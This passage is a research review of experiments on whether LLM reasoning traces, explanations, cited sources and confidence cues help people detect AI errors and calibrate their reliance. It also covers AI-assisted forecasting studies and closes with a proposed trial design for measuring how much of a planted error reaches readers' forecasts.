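Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) ran the most direct test in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in six formats: a direct answer, a plain step-by-step trace, several independent traces with a majority vote, a series of subquestions answered in order, a plan followed by its execution, and a solution based on a reusable template.

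The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. For nine of these, they planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces. Fifty people, recruited from classes that one of the researchers taught, completed the study. Each saw one of the nine problems in all six formats, with some traces sound and others flawed. For each trace, they picked the step they thought contained the error, "no error" or "I cannot determine".

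| Format | Voted most helpful | Noticed a planted error | Picked the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Subquestions | 22% | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Plan, then solve | 26% | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Template | 14% | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
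| Several traces | 0% | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 6% | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

In every format, readers recognized that 92–96% of the traces with planted errors were flawed. The formats differed in how often readers located the error and how often they suspected an error in a sound trace. The percentages for picking the right step cover only readers who chose a step. Among all flawed traces, readers located the error in 88% of the plain ones, 73% of those with subquestions and 50% of those with a plan.

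The readers' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. The plan format got the most votes for overall helpfulness, but none of the 12 readers who found the faulty step in it identified the type of error. The subquestion format got the most votes for helping readers evaluate a solution critically, but it also had the most false alarms.

However, the samples are small. If plain traces and subquestions produced false alarms at the same rate, a difference at least as large as that between 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 would still occur about 24% of the time. The gap between plain traces and plans in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance, because one at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two formats worked equally well.

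None of the problems was a forecast, and the design probably also made errors easier to notice than in practice. Readers saw six versions of one solution, so they could spot a wrong figure by comparing traces, whereas an auditor usually has only one record. The traces were also short, averaging fewer than four steps. About half of the plain-format traces contained an error, so readers had good reason to expect one.

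### What false alarms cost

Real records may be flawed much less often than those in the experiment, which makes false alarms more important. If a fraction π of records are flawed, and an auditor flags a fraction d of the flawed ones and f of the sound ones, then

share of flagged records that are flawed = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 records, 100 of them flawed, and detects errors at the rates Lim and colleagues report for picking the right step. With plain traces, the auditor flags about 95 flawed records and 69 sound ones, so 58% of the flags are correct. With subquestions, the auditor flags about 90 flawed records and 188 sound ones, so 33% are correct. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the false alarms take about 35 hours with plain traces and 94 with subquestions.

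Identifying the faulty step is a stricter test than noticing an error. These two results hardly change if noticing an error is enough, becoming 57% and 33%. The plan format's result rises from 25% to 36%, because its readers often noticed an error but blamed the wrong step.

With 2 false alarms in 26 plain traces, the true false-alarm rate for such traces could plausibly be from 1% to 25%, so the share of flagged records that are flawed could be from about 30% to 90%. That share also depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 1% of records were flawed, about 11% of the flags would be correct even with plain traces. An auditor might also become less alert when errors are rare, which the experiment didn't test.

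### Explanations that make an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check the answer. In its maze example, if a program reports only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the program found it.

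To support this, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanation made the answer checkable. It didn't happen in 21 of the other 24, including one in which people predicted stock prices with the help of written rationales. In the remaining three, the team did better than either alone with or without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were published, which could have influenced their decisions.

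This argument implies that no explanation can fully verify a forecast, because the outcome depends partly on things nobody can know yet. Readers can check only the facts, sources and arithmetic behind the forecast.

Researchers should also account for uncertainty when they judge how readers rely on AI advice. Many studies call it overreliance when someone accepts advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld object that if two loan applications are identical and only one borrower defaults, accepting the same advice would count as appropriate in one case and as overreliance in the other. They propose judging instead whether the reader relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment.

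### Agreement with right and wrong answers

If readers don't check an explanation, it may just make them more trusting. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and two-choice questions, along with answers from a fictitious assistant. The assistant was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, and the final column assumes people would react the same way to a more accurate assistant.

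| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy, assistant right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People often found the wrong answer more convincing because the correct answers were surprising. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the assistant, whether it was right or wrong. They still improved overall accuracy, and would improve it more with a better assistant. An explanation can therefore improve decisions on average while making people less likely to catch the remaining errors. People caught errors best when they saw only sources, but the links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate,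 which isn't always true of AI answers.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population and then gave figures that imply about half. Kim and colleagues note that Si and colleagues had found the same two effects in a smaller fact-checking study in 2024.

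The type of task makes a large difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

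Explanations were much more useful on logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions, and 20 people saw each version of its advice. With only the AI's answer, people were right 48.5% of the time and corrected 27.5% of the AI's errors. With an explanation from a language model, they were right 72.5% of the time and corrected 47.5% of the errors. They also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. Since they corrected more of its errors too, they weren't just becoming more trusting. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably by mistake, so the strength of the evidence for better error correction is unclear.

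This difference fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a reader can check a verbal argument against the wording of the question but may struggle to match a written description to a visual pattern. But checkability doesn't fully account for the results, because expert-written explanations of the same logic questions raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Even with the best explanations, readers missed more than half of the AI's errors.

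### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Someone reading a forecast may know something the model doesn't, such as what a supplier said on the phone. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing the model's reasoning makes people neglect such information. They had 752 people predict whether a company would hire job candidates. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI had the same information. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which was the best predictor, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

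In those later rounds, participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 81–82% when they saw some. The extra information raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when participants saw no reasoning, 16.2 when they saw brief reasoning and 15.0 when they saw extensive reasoning. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning made people rely less on their own knowledge.

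Part of that difference may arise because the gain is measured from the first 20 rounds. The researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy then, which left less room for improvement later. The higher agreement is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the starting point. People still relied too much on the AI even though they had to decide for themselves before seeing its advice, a common remedy for overreliance.

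### The effort of checking

Sources can help only the readers who open them, and in the experiment with the fictitious assistant, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time and those who didn't were right 24.2% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher and opened sources in about 64% of cases, compared with 26% online. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how often people check sources when nobody is watching.

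An explanation can make an answer easier to check, as the path through the maze does. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues as finding that people verify an answer only when doing so takes little enough effort. A forecast would be easier to check if it quoted the relevant sentence next to each claim instead of linking to a long report.

Reasoning traces can be far longer than those in the six-format experiment. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens for one small model on mathematics questions. Its tool divides a trace into labeled phases with summaries, which readers can open to see the original text. In a test with 18 people, participants understood the reasoning better and reported less effort with two versions of this display than with the raw trace.

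This is compatible with the good results for plain traces. Headings and subquestions may only give the reader more to check in a four-step trace, but a reader may need them to find anything in a trace with hundreds of steps. Felder and colleagues measured whether people understood the model's strategy, not whether they found errors in it. A summary could even hide an error by leaving out the faulty step.

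### How readers interpret confidence

Readers judge how reliable an answer is even when it comes without a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

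The researchers selected questions from across the models' range of confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. People may have overestimated the models partly because they expected them to do as well as usual, but that can't explain the effect of length. The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that their opening words expressed low, medium or high confidence to match the model's token probabilities. This brought readers' estimates closer to the truth and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

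The hiring experiment found no such effect of length, since brief and extensive reasoning increased agreement about equally. But the two studies measured different things, and people may feel more confident after reading a longer explanation without changing their decision, particularly if they have already made up their minds. The extensive version in the hiring experiment also gave three lines of reasoning for the same conclusion, so the second and third may have added little.

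People don't always make good use of the probabilities they are shown. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues gave one group the AI's probability for each possible answer. This group rated the display as clearer than the explanations and was right 60.5% of the time, but a simple rule using the same probabilities was right 69.5% of the time. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keep the person's answer. The researchers applied the rule after the experiment, so its advantage may be somewhat inflated. On the logic questions, showing probabilities didn't help. Accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for the AI's answer alone.

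People also don't seem to weigh AI advice as Bayes' rule would suggest. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people estimated the probability that someone was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation of "over" or "under" and revised their estimates. On average they moved toward the recommendation, and further when it contradicted an estimate close to 0% or 100%. Under Bayes' rule, moderately reliable advice should move such extreme estimates less. Some of the extreme first estimates may have been careless, in which case people would have moved back toward the middle anyway.

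These experiments tested confidence in an answer or a bare recommendation, and none tested how readers interpret a 70% forecast. Some may think it means the event will happen, and others may think it describes the quality of the evidence. The intelligence and climate guidelines described earlier exist largely to prevent the second misreading, but there is little recent evidence on how often it occurs with AI forecasts.

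### People who forecast with an AI assistant

Only a few experiments have people make real forecasts with AI help. In the largest, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of 2023, such as a stock index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters. Another group could consult the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

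Both GPT-4 groups forecast more accurately than the control group. Average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors, were 0.68 with the good assistant, 0.64 with the biased one and 0.89 in the control group. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not statistically significant, although the biased assistant was much less accurate than the good one when the researchers asked each for forecasts directly. Its forecast of migrant arrivals was almost six times the true figure, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

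One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, the errors were 0.40 with the good assistant, 0.47 with the deliberately biased one and 0.67 for the control group. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data. Even so, people with the biased assistant did better than people without a forecasting assistant. Many participants probably didn't know the right order of magnitude for these quantities, so a rough figure could help them even if it was well off. The same advice might do more harm on yes-or-no questions, where people already have a sensible range.

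*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a smaller pilot with 30 live questions from Polymarket. People in teams of three made individual forecasts, with or without a language model. Ming sorted those who had a model by how they used it.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
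| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The people who used the model as a check scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Ming reports that they used the model to support their reasoning instead of to challenge it. If this result holds, it is a bad sign for human oversight, because an auditor's work is similar to checking a judgment against a second opinion.

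However, the evidence is weak. Ming identified these styles afterwards rather than assigning people to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Teammates' forecasts were probably not independent, and the two most interesting groups had nine members each. The questions were on a public market, so some participants may have looked up the price, which would explain scores close to the market's. Averaged over all three styles, people with AI scored about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it.

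In both experiments, participants could ask the assistants for a number, an explanation or both, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse with the number alone.

### The missing experiment

No published trial seems to have given people the same AI forecasts with and without the reasoning and measured how many errors they caught. Most of the methods for such a trial already exist. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) isolates the effect of a rationale in a pension experiment by recommending the same portfolio with or without an explanatory paragraph. In *Graphionale* (2026), people answer a question, read a model's rationale and then revise their answer, and five of the 15 rationales support a wrong answer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people make a forecast, get advice from an AI or a human expert, and then make a final forecast.

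A trial could combine these designs with records that show how the probability was calculated. Researchers would copy a sound record, plant one error in the copy, such as a wrong base rate or a news report counted twice, and recalculate the probability. Each reader would make a forecast, see one version and revise the forecast. Some readers would see only the AI's probability, while others would also see plain reasoning, a structured record, or a record with the key passages from its sources. Readers would also report any error they found and where it was.

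The fraction of the planted error that reaches readers' final forecasts is then

(average final forecast with the flawed version − average with the sound version) / (flawed probability − sound probability)

Suppose the sound version gives 40% and the flawed version 60%. If readers end up at 44% and 52% on average, their forecasts differ by 8 points instead of 20, so 40% of the error remains. The researchers could calculate this without waiting for the event, so luck in the outcome wouldn't affect it.

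A low figure could also mean that readers ignored the AI altogether, so the trial would need a third version, in which real new evidence makes the probability differ from the one in the sound version. If seeing the reasoning helped, readers would resist the planted error but still respond to the new evidence. If it only made them more trusting, both the error and the evidence would have a larger effect on their forecasts.

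Most of the records should be sound, as they presumably would be in practice, and each reader should see only one version of each record. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in false alarms as large as that between 7.7% and 20.8%, a study would need about 110 sound records per format, each judged by a different person. The six-format study had about 25 per format. If the questions had not yet resolved, researchers could later score the final forecasts too, and pay participants based on those scores. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tied participants' chance of winning a $4 bonus to their average Brier score.
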